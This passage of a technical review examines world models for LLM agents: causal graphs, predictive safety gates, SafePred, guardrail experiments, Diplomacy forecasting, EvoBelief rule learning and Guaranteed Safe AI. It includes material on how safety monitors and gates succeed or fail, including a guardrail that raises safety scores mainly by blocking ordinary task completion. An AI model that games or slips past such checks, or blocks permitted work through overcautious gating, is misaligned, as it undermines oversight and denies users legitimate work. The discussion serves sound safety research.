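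T is the total effect of k on j, and each path p follows the direction of the connections. B_c is the strength of connection c, the change in the receiving module for each unit of change in the sending one. (It is a matrix if the modules have several variables.)

In the candle shop, suppose a newsletter program announces price cuts and writes to more customers when the cut is larger. With invented strengths, the connections are:

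```
price      -> orders        -15 candles per dollar
price      -> newsletter   -100 e-mails per dollar
newsletter -> orders        +0.05 candles per e-mail
orders     -> packing       +0.1 hours per candle
```

Price affects packing time through two paths. The direct path contributes -15 × 0.1 = -1.5 hours per dollar, and the path through the newsletter contributes -100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = -0.5. The total is -2, so each dollar off the price adds two hours of packing.

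The result is valid only under several assumptions:

- The graph contains every real connection. Without the newsletter, the program would predict 1.5 hours per dollar instead of 2.
- Acting on one module leaves the mechanisms of the others as they were. If the staff pack faster whenever they see a sale coming, the figure of 0.1 hours no longer holds.
- The local models are accurate, because their errors travel along the same paths as the effects.
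- Feedback loops die out. If each hour of extra work eventually causes another half hour, the total effect is twice the initial one, and at 0.9 hours it is ten times as large. At one hour or more, the predicted effect and its errors grow without limit.

Song and Cai also derive a condition for when the causal model must predict better than an observational one, which learns only what usually follows what. Write b for the bias that hidden confounding causes in the observational model's prediction for module k, and ε for the largest mean squared error of any local model. If each module has one variable and the graph contains every real connection, the condition is

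$$|T_{j \leftarrow k}\, b| > \sqrt{\varepsilon}\, \sum_{v} |T_{j \leftarrow v}|$$

where v runs over all modules that can affect j. The confounding bias that arrives at j must be larger than the local errors that can arrive there. A developer can't check this in practice, because b depends on a factor that nobody recorded. If there is no confounding, b is zero and the condition never holds. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, makes the same point from the other side. If the agent's model includes the full state and nothing unrecorded drives both action and outcome, ordinary prediction from logs already gives the right answer, provided the logs cover the relevant actions and states.

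### One price cut through the loop

Suppose the candles cost 12 dollars, packing takes 15 hours a week, and the staff have 22 hours available. The language model proposes a price of 8 dollars.

Causal Compose first checks prerequisites by looking up the parents of the module in which the action would take place. If a prerequisite is missing, it has the model revise the action. For example, if the shop can change a price only after the stock module has confirmed the inventory, the agent has to get that confirmation first. However, not every parent is a prerequisite. The newsletter influences orders, but customers can order without it. The graph alone therefore doesn't determine which parents an action needs or what state they must be in.

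Prerequisites need separate treatment because a model that learns from records often fails to learn them. If an action nearly always had the same result in the data, the model learns that result as a general rule and predicts it even when the action is impossible. *AGWM* (2026) explains that such errors compound over several steps because each predicted step starts from incorrect information about what the agent can do. It uses a separate graph of prerequisites to track which actions are currently possible, and this reduced multi-step prediction errors in simulated games.

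The gate then checks the predicted effects. The 4-dollar cut adds 4 × 2 = 8 hours of packing, for a total of 23. Only 22 hours are available, so the gate returns the proposal for revision. The model then proposes a price of 9 dollars, the predicted total falls to 21 hours, and the agent carries out the change. If the program had missed the newsletter, it would have predicted 21 hours for the original proposal, and the gate would have let it through.

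No rule about prices was necessary, but somebody had to decide that more than 22 hours of packing is bad. Song and Cai have the agent revise actions with "conflicting predicted effects", but they don't define what counts as a conflict, so a developer would have to list the outcomes to avoid. That is usually easier than listing every action that could cause them.

After the action, the program compares the prediction with what happened. For each module j it computes the residual

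$$e_{j,t+1} = X_{j,t+1} - \hat{X}_{j,t+1}$$

which is the observed state minus the predicted one. If packing actually takes 24 hours, the residual is 3. The program passes it on to the next decision and adds the outcome to the evidence about the connections.

A residual for every module helps locate the error. If the number of orders was as predicted, the error lies in the packing model. If the shop sold 30 more candles than predicted, the extra candles account for the three hours, and the error lies further upstream. One week's residual still isn't enough to distinguish a wrong connection from an unusual week, and Song and Cai give no formula for how much a residual should change the model. As with Chimera's retraining, the feedback also can't correct a prediction that wrongly keeps the agent from acting.

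### Prediction without control

In prediction-only mode, Causal Compose forecasts effects without changing what the agent does, while in control mode it runs the full loop. A system could forecast accurately and still add nothing in control mode, for instance if the agent would have chosen the same actions anyway.

Song and Cai tested prediction in a simulation with known causes. Without confounding, the mean squared error was 0.043 for the observational model and 0.040 for the causal one. At the highest level of confounding, the observational model's error rose to 16.3, while the causal model's stayed at 0.040. The gap between their errors also widened from 1.3 to 4.8 as the models predicted further ahead. It narrowed by about half when the agent's recorded actions revealed more about the hidden factor. Longer causal chains should also widen the gap, but the results were irregular: 3.4 for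 a chain of one step, 3.3 for six steps and 4.2 for eight.

The causal model in these comparisons had the true graph, so the results show how much a correct graph helps under confounding. They do not show how well Causal Compose predicts with a graph it has recovered itself. In a separate test, its recovered connections reached an F1 score of 0.889 with the largest number of trials.

### Results with agents

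The behavioural tests used ALFWorld, a set of 134 text-based household tasks, and the retail and airline tasks from τ-bench. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed.

| What the agent had | ALFWorld | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.79 | 38.10 | 18.19 |
| Observational model of past sequences | 37.31 | 33.33 | 33.33 |
| Correlations between modules | 35.07 | 43.94 | 21.86 |
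| Hand-written structure, no control | 45.52 | 38.10 | 19.05 |
| Hand-written structure with control | 42.54 | 47.62 | 14.29 |
| True causal graph | 42.54 | 52.38 | 23.81 |
| Causal Compose | 49.55 | 54.86 | 39.05 |

Causal Compose came first in all three columns. Song and Cai emphasize its lead over the observational model, 12 points in ALFWorld and 22 in retail. But the observational model did worse than no world model in both. Causal Compose's lead over the best alternative without causal or hand-written structure is 8 points in ALFWorld, 11 in retail and 6 in airline.

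Even these leads are uncertain. Many of the τ-bench scores are exact multiples of one twenty-first, so each domain probably had only 21 tasks, each worth almost 5 points. The 49.55% score in ALFWorld doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks. It would fit an average over five runs, while every other ALFWorld score fits a single run. Song and Cai do not name the language model, and they advise readers to treat results without confidence intervals as diagnostic comparisons rather than precise rankings.

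The most informative row is for the agent given the true causal graph. In ALFWorld it completed 57 tasks, one more than the agent with no world model, and on the airline tasks it did worse than the observational model. Causal Compose can't have beaten it by having a better graph, so the difference must come from how the system used the graph, the wording of the prompts, or chance.

Song and Cai report no run of Causal Compose in prediction-only mode on these tasks. The closest comparison is between the two agents with hand-written structure, which, judging by their names, differ only in control. The agent with control completed four fewer tasks in ALFWorld. If the retail and airline domains had 21 tasks each, it completed two more in retail and one fewer in airline. These differences are too small to show whether control helps or harms. Running Causal Compose with the gate switched off would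 have tested this more directly.

The wording of the prompt mattered at least as much. Two other variants in the τ-bench results appear to be the same system with different prompts. The one with the full prompt completed 54.29% of retail tasks and 38.57% of airline tasks, almost the same as Causal Compose. Without a "constraint verb", the scores fell to 48.57% and 27.81%. In another τ-bench test, highlighting the current goal in the prompt raised success from 45% to 75% for the agent with the true graph and from 45% to 60% for one with a recovered graph, although the graphs stayed the same. Control probably works partly through text that the language model can ignore, since a verb would hardly matter this much if the gate were a program that simply blocked bad actions.

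Song and Cai also report that immediate feedback raised success from 45% to 55%. If this test had 20 tasks, as the round percentages suggest, the gain is two tasks, too few to show that feeding back prediction errors works.

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) found in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* that accurate predictions often don't improve an agent's decisions. They gave nine models an exact copy of the environment in which to try out actions first. On average over four kinds of task, success fell by 4 to 8 points for six models, stayed the same for one, and rose by 1 or 2 points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Forcing the agents to simulate before acting made the results worse. Common failures included repeating the same actions and repeatedly replanning without making progress. Because the predictions could not be wrong, this experiment separates prediction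 from control more cleanly than Song and Cai's does. Newer models may use a simulator better.

### When the causal model helped

In Song and Cai's data, causal world models helped most clearly with prediction when a hidden factor influenced both the action and the outcome. Without such a factor, the observational model was almost as good. These results support a narrower conclusion than Song and Cai's claim that causal world models help when an agent can identify the dependencies and act on them.

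The best behavioural results are on τ-bench retail, where both the true graph and Causal Compose did well. Tasks there often require steps in a certain order, and the state of one service determines what another can do. The evidence from other structured tools is thin. On API-Bank, another test of tool use, success rose from 3.61% with the observational model to 4.64% with a recovered graph and 5.67% with the true one, which is consistent with 7, 9 and 11 tasks out of 194. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school experiments, the average score rose only from 14.8 to 17.7, but the agent needed 42% fewer calls to the language model, which may be the more useful result.

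None of these benchmarks is known to contain the kind of hidden confounding that the theory requires. A retail agent working from a database and a conversation can usually see whatever influences its choices. The gains in τ-bench may therefore come from reminding the model of the order of steps, which a written list of prerequisites could do without causal estimation. The hand-written structures in the table tested this idea, but they used a simpler prompt.

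### A predicted limit and a fixed rule

In the candle example, a rule limiting price cuts to 3 dollars would have led to the same price as the gate. Such a rule takes little effort, needs no data and gives the same result every time. But the right limit depends on the week. If one of the packers is ill, even a 2-dollar cut may be too much, while in a quiet week a 5-dollar cut might do no harm. The gate adjusts to such changes, as long as the model has learned about them.

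Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, describe harms that computer-using agents can cause and that are hard to express as rules. For example, an agent may get a project running by upgrading the computer's main installation of Python, but break system services that depend on the old version. SafePred uses a language model to predict such consequences and blocks actions with a high predicted risk. On the benchmark OS-Harm, agents using SafePred complied with the safety policies in 99% of tasks, compared with 92% for agents that had the policies in their prompt and 87% for agents with no protection.

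The agents could ignore the policies in their prompt, so this isn't a comparison with an enforced rule. SafePred's predictor also reads the written policies, so it doesn't replace them. The difference is also small for harms that appear only later. The percentages are consistent with 44 such tasks, of which unprotected agents handled 41 safely and agents with SafePred handled all 44 safely. Agents given a general safety warning in the prompt also handled all 44 safely, but they completed only one task.

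A gate makes the wrong decision when the predicted and actual results fall on opposite sides of the limit. Suppose the limit on packing time is 22 hours and prediction errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 hours. The gate then has a 31% chance of approving a cut that leads to 23 hours, and the same chance of blocking one that leads to 21 hours. If the gate instead blocks any cut predicted to exceed 20 hours, the chance of the wrong approval falls to 7%, but the chance of the wrong refusal rises to 69%.

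Song and Cai report no such error rates for their gate, but Madapathi measured how often a similar gate allowed violations. His program, which used no language model, simulated six candidate actions three steps ahead in artificial systems with 10 or 20 variables. It discarded any predicted to push a certain variable past a safety limit, and did nothing if none remained. A gate that predicted no effects allowed a violation in 27 to 39% of cases, depending on the system. A gate that used the true equations but slightly noisy readings of the current state allowed one in 4 to 16% of cases.

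Madapathi scored the learned models on a scale where the gate with the true equations scores 0 and the gate that predicted no effects scores 1.

| Test | Causal model | Best model without causal structure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 variables, one changed at a time | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 10 variables, two changed at once (never seen in training) | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 20 variables, one changed at a time | 0.41 | 0.53 |

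The difference in the top row could be chance. The advantage was clearest for combinations of actions that were not in the training data, where joining separately learned mechanisms should help most. When the causal model had to infer its variables instead of using the observed ones, its score rose to 0.68, worse than any of the alternatives. These systems also closely matched the causal model's assumptions, so real ones would probably be harder.

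An earlier version of Madapathi's paper claimed a 36-fold reduction in violations. He withdrew the claim after finding that the model had learned a graph with no connections. The test had not revealed this because each action changed the safety variable or the goal variable directly, so a model could pass without predicting any indirect effect. A benchmark for Causal Compose's gate would need actions that are harmless in the module where they occur but do damage two or three modules away.

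It would also need a control for the act of checking. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with no predictions, with predictions as optional advice, and with predictions as a gate. In office-type tasks, advice changed the safety score by -3 to +3 points out of 100. The gate raised it by 3 to 10 points for all four models, but it used six times as many tokens and lowered one model's task completion by 8 points. In household tasks, the gate increased the share of tasks completed safely for only one of the four models.

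Zhao and colleagues then replaced the predictions with irrelevant text for one of the models but kept the gate. The safety score rose by another 3 points, while task completion fell by 10. When they inverted the predictions, safety reached 90 and task completion dropped to 14. An agent that gets little done has few chances to cause harm, so a higher safety score doesn't show that the gate's predictions were right. Song and Cai could test Causal Compose the same way by shuffling the connections in its causal graph. If success stayed the same, the gain would come from making the model reconsider its actions, and the graph would be unnecessary.

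Until such tests exist, a shop would do better to use the gate in addition to its rules. The rule checker runs first and covers every harm that can be described in advance. The gate then checks the actions the rules permit and may block some of them, but a favourable prediction never overrides a rule. With this order, a wrong prediction can block a good price cut or let through a harm that the rules would have missed anyway, but it can't lead to a sale below cost.

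## Language models as predictors of an action's effects

Chimera and Causal Compose learn effects from data, so they have little basis for predicting the effects of an action that the data don't contain, such as selling the candles in a bundle with matches. A language model can give a prediction for any action someone can describe. Since it already supplies the proposals, a developer may want it to predict their results too. Researchers have tried asking the model directly, correcting its answers with rules tested in the environment, and having it write the environment's mechanics as a program.

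### Predicting the next board in Diplomacy

Many tests of language models as world models use environments that change only when the agent acts. A shop's environment also changes when rivals change their prices and customers make their own decisions. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this harder case with records from Polymarket, a market for bets on future events, and from the board game Diplomacy. In Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets across a map of Europe to capture supply centres. They write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. A program called the rules engine computes the exact result of any set of orders, so the researchers could also check predictions about moves that nobody had made.

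The models received the current board and had to write out the next one. In one version of the task, the input included every player's orders, so the models only had to apply the rules of the game. In the other, it included only the agent's own orders, so they also had to predict what the other six players would do. Ni and colleagues only prompted GPT-6-Sol, but fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples from human games. The table shows how often each model predicted the whole board correctly.

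| | All orders known | Only the agent's orders known |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | 40.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, 20,000 examples | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, 320,000 examples | 93.8% | 24.4% |

Training on more examples taught Qwen3-8B the rules almost completely but hardly helped it predict what the other players would do. In movement phases, where the players' orders affect each other most, the model trained on 320,000 examples predicted 87.7% of boards correctly when it was given all the orders and 1.9% when it wasn't. Assuming that the other six players would do nothing also gave 1.9%.

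A single misplaced unit makes the whole board count as wrong, so the test is strict. But even on a score that counts units one by one, Qwen3-8B with 20,000 examples reached only 84.3 out of 100 without the other players' orders, compared with 81.5 for predicting that nothing on the board would change. The researchers ran GPT-6-Sol at a low reasoning setting, so it might have done better with more time to reason.

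### Plans that succeed only inside the model

To find out how such errors affect decisions, Ni and colleagues had an agent play ten phases from each of 500 starting positions. The agent succeeded if it ended with at least as many supply centres as it started with. DipNet, a program trained to imitate human players, chose the orders for the agent and its six opponents. In the real engine, the agent succeeded in 65.0% of games.

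The researchers then used a language model to simulate the same games. The model predicted each new board, and DipNet chose orders based on the predictions. Finally, they replayed the agent's orders in the real engine, where the opponents responded to the true board.

| | Success inside the model | Success when replayed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol, only the agent's orders known | 83.6% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, only the agent's orders known | 82.8% | 42.2% |
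| GPT-6-Sol, all orders known | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, all orders known | 55.6% | 50.6% |

When GPT-6-Sol was given only the agent's orders, the games it simulated ended in success more than twice as often as the replays. The predicted opponents may have been less dangerous than the real ones. The gap does not come from choosing a plan whose estimate happened to be too high, because the agent had not searched for the most promising plan.

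The replays make the plans look worse than they would be in practice, because the agent had to follow orders it had chosen up to ten phases earlier. In real play, an agent would look at the actual board before each move and could revise its plan.

Another experiment comes closer to the selection step in Chimera. At each movement phase, DipNet supplied up to ten sets of orders, the language model predicted the board after each, and a program picked the set that led to the most supply centres, with a small bonus for surviving units. Given the opponents' orders, a Qwen3-1.7B trained on 320,000 examples chose almost as well as the engine. In a real game those orders are secret, and without them the agent gained almost nothing from having more candidates. The predicted gain kept rising with the number of candidates while the real gain didn't, which is the same selection bias that affects Chimera's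 estimates.

Ni and colleagues suggest that agents should consider a range of possible responses instead of a single predicted one. Suppose a price cut would earn the candle shop an extra 2,000 dollars if its rival does nothing and lose it 4,000 if the rival matches the cut, which has a 40% probability. A model that predicts only the most likely outcome will forecast a gain of 2,000 dollars, but the average weighted by probability is 0.6 × 2,000 - 0.4 × 4,000, a loss of 400 dollars.

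### Orders that nobody gave

An agent that compares options needs to predict the effects of actions it did not take. For each recorded Diplomacy move in this test, Ni and colleagues replaced the agent's orders, kept everyone else's, and used the game engine to compute the true difference. When the new orders led to exactly the same board, Qwen3-8B still predicted a difference in 59.6% of cases if it did not know the other players' orders, and in 29.4% if it did.

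A formula from the study helps explain this. Write a for the agent's action, b for the other players' actions, H for the record so far and O for the next observation. Then:

$$P(O \mid H, a) = \sum_b P(b \mid H, a)\, P(O \mid H, a, b)$$

The first factor predicts the other players' actions, and the second predicts the result of everyone's actions together. A model trained on records of play can get the first factor wrong. Suppose French players usually order their armies to support an English attack only when they have reason to expect one. In the records, a French support order is then good evidence that England is attacking. If the researchers replace that order with another, the model may predict that England will not attack. But the English player wrote the attack order in secret and cannot react to the change. For do(a), the first factor should therefore be P(b | H), which doesn't depend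 on a.

Ni and colleagues describe the result as a mix of the action's effect and the effect of wrong or inconsistent guesses about the other players. Knowing the real orders helped Qwen3-8B so much because it no longer had to guess.

It did not help GPT-6-Sol, whose rate of false differences rose from 40.4% to 83.3%, partly because the model is inconsistent. When the researchers repeated identical prompts at a temperature of zero, it gave the same answer every time in only 3 of 17 groups. An effect is the difference between two predictions, so random variation in either one looks like an effect. Averaging several answers can reduce this noise but does not remove systematic error.

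The Polymarket data suggest that a model can forecast well without estimating effects well. Given only the agent's own orders, Qwen3-8B correctly predicted the direction of the price over the next hour 60.2% of the time, compared with 48.5% for GPT-6-Sol. But when the researchers switched the agent's orders between buying and selling, Qwen3-8B's prediction moved in the expected direction in only 52.3% of cases, compared with 84.1% for GPT-6-Sol. Nobody can rerun the market, so the expected direction comes from average price movements in the records and may be confounded.

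### Predictions tied to tested rules

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, keep the language model as a predictor but correct it with rules that an agent learns as it works. These rules describe what an action does, whereas a rule checker's rules determine whether the agent may take it. Each has the form

$$C \land A \Rightarrow Y$$

which means that if condition C holds and the agent takes action A, the observable result Y follows. The system handles a rule in these steps:

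1. The language model predicts the result of an action before the agent takes it. If the real result differs, or if the next decision depends on something unknown, the system forms one or more hypotheses. In household tasks, ordinary code derives them from the recorded changes of state.
2. Later actions test each hypothesis. In some environments the agent also runs experiments, and the program fixes in advance which results would support or contradict the hypothesis. If the condition did not hold or the result was not visible, the test counts for neither side.
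3. A hypothesis becomes a validated rule after support from at least two episodes involving different objects. The event that suggested the hypothesis does not count as support.
4. If a result contradicts a validated rule, the program first narrows the rule to the cases that the remaining evidence supports. If too little evidence remains, the rule loses its influence until new support arrives. After repeated contradictions with no support left, the program drops it.

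In one household task, the goal was to cool a mug. An agent without learned rules tried to cool it from across the kitchen because the model had predicted that this would work. This failed, and the agent never recovered. EvoBelief had already learned from bread and lettuce that an object cools only if the agent is holding it and standing at the open fridge, so it moved to the fridge first and finished in ten decisions.

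### Why the predictor may not choose

The predictor's prompt forbids it to "propose, edit, select, authorize, or recommend an action". A separate call to the same language model drafts the agent's action without access to the learned rules. The predictor then predicts the effects of each candidate action, and a program applies any validated rules that fit the situation and selects an action. The predictor's forecasts can still influence the selection, but the predictor cannot authorize a rule to change those forecasts.

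This separation prevents the agent from acting on an untested belief just because the model's wording is confident. It also avoids biasing the evidence. If a rule recommends an action and the action succeeds, that success may be weak evidence about cases in which the agent would not have followed the rule. Wang and colleagues therefore do not count successes that a rule brought about as independent support for that rule.

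### What the learned rules achieved

The main test on household tasks used the same 134 ALFWorld tasks as Song and Cai's test. The predicting agent was compared with ReAct, which reasons and acts without a separate predictor; WorldEvolver, which learns from prediction errors but has no such validation step; and a version of itself without learned rules. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed, with and without a memory of earlier tasks.

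| | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 with memory | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 33.6 | 45.5 | 46.3 | 50.0 |
| Predictions without learned rules | 42.5 | 57.5 | 44.8 | 55.2 |
| WorldEvolver | 35.1 | 59.0 | 61.9 | 72.4 |
| EvoBelief | 66.4 | 68.7 | 76.1 | 76.9 |

Without memory, EvoBelief's task completion rate was 24 percentage points higher than that of the agent without learned rules when both used Haiku 4.5, and 31 points higher when both used GPT-5.4. Memory narrows these gaps because it supplies some of the same information as the learned rules. With GPT-5.4 and memory, EvoBelief's lead over WorldEvolver is small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.36).

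The rules were accurate where the agent relied on them. They changed 1,115 decisions across the four settings, and the next observation fully confirmed the predicted effect in 907 of them. Most of the others were inconclusive, usually because the rule predicted that the agent would see a container's contents, but the agent reached the container and found it closed.

ALFWorld suits this method well because it needs no more than ten rules, such as "taking an object requires an empty hand", and an action always has the same result under the same conditions. The designers also supplied the vocabulary of objects and states from which the program builds its hypotheses, so the system could not have discovered a cause outside that vocabulary.

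A shop would need stricter tests. If sales rise in half of all weeks for unrelated reasons, a useless change to the website has a 25% chance of being followed by a rise twice in a row. About five out of 20 such changes would produce a "validated" rule. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that random effects require statistical tests instead of fixed counts. Even in a deterministic environment, they found no clear benefit from requiring independent confirmation. Agents in a set of grid puzzles succeeded in 69.6% of episodes with this requirement and 68.3% when they could act on a rule after it was supported once.

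The same puzzles test how the agent handles a change in its environment. The agent has to open a locked door with one of three keys and lift a box in the next room. The red key matches the door but never works. The blue key works for the first 20 episodes, and then, without notice, only the green one does. Some versions also require an odd extra step, such as closing the door before lifting the box. On puzzles the researchers set aside during development, EvoBelief succeeded in 63% of episodes before the switch and 76% after it. The agent without learned rules succeeded in 1.3% of episodes overall. EvoBelief depended on its experiments. In an earlier set of puzzles, its success rate fell from 79% to 0.4% without them.

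### World models written as programs

A developer can have a language model write the environment's rules as a program, called a world model, instead of asking for one prediction at a time. A planner, a program that searches through sequences of actions, can then run the world model thousands of times with little computation. People can also read and test the world model.

A model-written program can greatly improve planning if it is correct. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compares planners in a simulated software project, scored by shipped work minus penalties for bugs and technical debt. A planner that looked three steps ahead with a model-written program scored 7.5, the same as when it used the true environment. A simple heuristic scored 5.0, and random actions averaged 3.8. A planner that used a language model to predict each next state scored 0.0, but it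 could look only two steps ahead because the predictions were slow.

The program in that comparison reproduced the environment exactly. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) examines the partially observable stochastic games that five language models write when given only a description in ordinary language. Such a game is a formal description that lists the players, the possible states, each player's actions, the probability of each next state, and what each player can observe.

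The study collected 410 such world models and judged them in three ways:

- Mechanical checks test whether the model runs and is consistent, for example whether the probabilities add up to one.
- Structural checks compare it with a reference. For nine small games, the researchers wrote the reference themselves. A program matches states and actions that differ only in name, then compares everything that can happen within three steps.
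- Semantic checks look for elements that the description requires and for assumptions it doesn't support. The researchers planned to have people judge this too, but the results so far come only from automatic checks.

For the nine games, 134 of 135 world models passed the mechanical checks and all 135 passed the semantic checks, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The average structural F1 score was 0.37. Of the 107 that did not match, 99 had a different number of end states, 55 had extra states, and 52 had extra transitions.

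Extra states in a program can mislead a planner. Claude Opus 5 wrote a program for an auction game that permitted two bids, with instructions not to invent others. The program allowed four bids and had 101 states. It ran without errors, but a planner using it could recommend a bid that doesn't exist in the game. All 27 of Claude Opus 5's programs for the games were mechanically valid, but only one matched its reference.

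In open-ended situations with several people and competing interests, the models' typical error was leaving out expected elements. Four of the five models reproduced only 21 to 38% of them, and Claude Opus 5 reproduced 72% but added much that the reference did not contain. Mechanical validity was also lower, at 104 out of 135.

A low score does not always mean that a program is wrong, because the structural check penalizes a correct program that describes the same game in more detail. One of the researchers' own hand-written test models scored only 0.68 for this reason. A less strict comparison gave the five models average scores of 0.52 to 0.82 on the same games. Two people might also model an open-ended situation differently without either being wrong. But repeated attempts at the same task often disagreed, and only 4 of the 45 combinations of model and game matched the reference in all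 three attempts. A single generated program is therefore a poor basis for decisions until somebody has checked it.

### How a wrong program misleads a planner

Djaffal and colleagues did not measure the effect of these errors on planning. In principle, even a rare error can do great damage, because a planner looks for the actions with the best predicted results and may find them exactly where the program is wrong. Suppose a model writes this program for the candle shop:

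```
def next_week(state, price, discount):
    sales = usual_sales(price, state.season)
    if discount:
        sales = sales * 1.5
    profit = sales * (price - state.cost)
    return sales, profit
```

Like an estimator trained on one-week outcomes, the program leaves out the drop in sales after a discount. If only one of the past 50 weeks followed a discount, the program could predict the other 49 correctly and be 98% accurate. But a planner using it might choose a discount every week, and then every prediction from the second week on would be wrong.

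*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) found this problem in games. A program written by a language model predicted all the sampled moves correctly and was more than 98% accurate in the positions the planner visited, but the planner still lost systematically because the program lacked a rule that decided games. The study recommends testing a world model on the situations the planner's search reaches, or by letting the planner play. It also found that completing the written description of the game worked better than trying to repair the program with examples.

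### When proposer and predictor share an error

If the language model that proposes an action also predicts that it will work, the prediction adds little evidence, because the same error in the model may have produced both the proposal and the prediction.

In Wang and colleagues' grid puzzles, for example, the agent without learned rules used Haiku 4.5 both to draft actions and to predict their results. The model proposed the red key because it matched the door, and predicted for the same reason that the key would open the door. According to Wang and colleagues, the predictor never overruled a draft. In a version without the odd extra steps, where the model's ordinary assumptions were more often right, the same agent succeeded in about half of the episodes. The puzzles were designed to contradict the model's assumptions, so they show how the failure occurs but not how common it is.

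The cost of a shared error depends on how many bad proposals the predictor approves. Write b for the share of proposals that are bad, f for the share of bad proposals that the predictor approves, and g for the share of good ones that it approves. Then:

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{b f}{b f + (1 - b)\, g}$$

Suppose 30% of proposals are bad and the predictor approves 90% of the good ones. If its errors are unrelated to the proposer's and it approves only 20% of the bad ones, about 9% of approved actions are bad. If it tends to make the same errors as the proposer and approves 80% of the bad ones, about 28% of approved actions are bad, which is little better than the 30% without a predictor.

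Asking the same model five times doesn't help if all five answers depend on the same belief. A model from another company may help, but its errors may not be independent, since different models learn from much of the same text. In Djaffal and colleagues' study, the outputs of all five models matched the reference poorly on some of the same games, though the researchers suspect those games allow several reasonable descriptions.

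The predictor is more useful if it has information that the proposer lacks. For the shop, this could be an estimate from randomized prices, a stock count or the result of a small trial. A developer can measure f by collecting past proposals that turned out badly and counting how many the predictor would have approved. The predictor must not see the outcomes. The collection should include actions that the agent tried at random, because the predictor will already have filtered the others.

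### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024, before these experiments, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed Guaranteed Safe AI, an approach that checks an AI system's actions against a formal world model. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world. A specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

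The last condition limits what the proof can guarantee, as with Chimera's formal check. If the world model left out the candle shop's newsletter, the verifier could correctly prove that a price cut was safe in that model, but the shop would still deliver late.

Nearly all the model-written programs for simple games ran correctly, but most did not match the intended game, which suggests that a language model cannot yet supply the world model by itself. These results don't refute the proposal, which does not require a language model to write the world model unaided. People could review it, and the system could compare its predictions with what happens. But if later observations contradicted the world model, any proof based on it would have to lose its force, as a rule does in EvoBelief, and somebody would have to decide in advance what the system may do until a new proof is ready.
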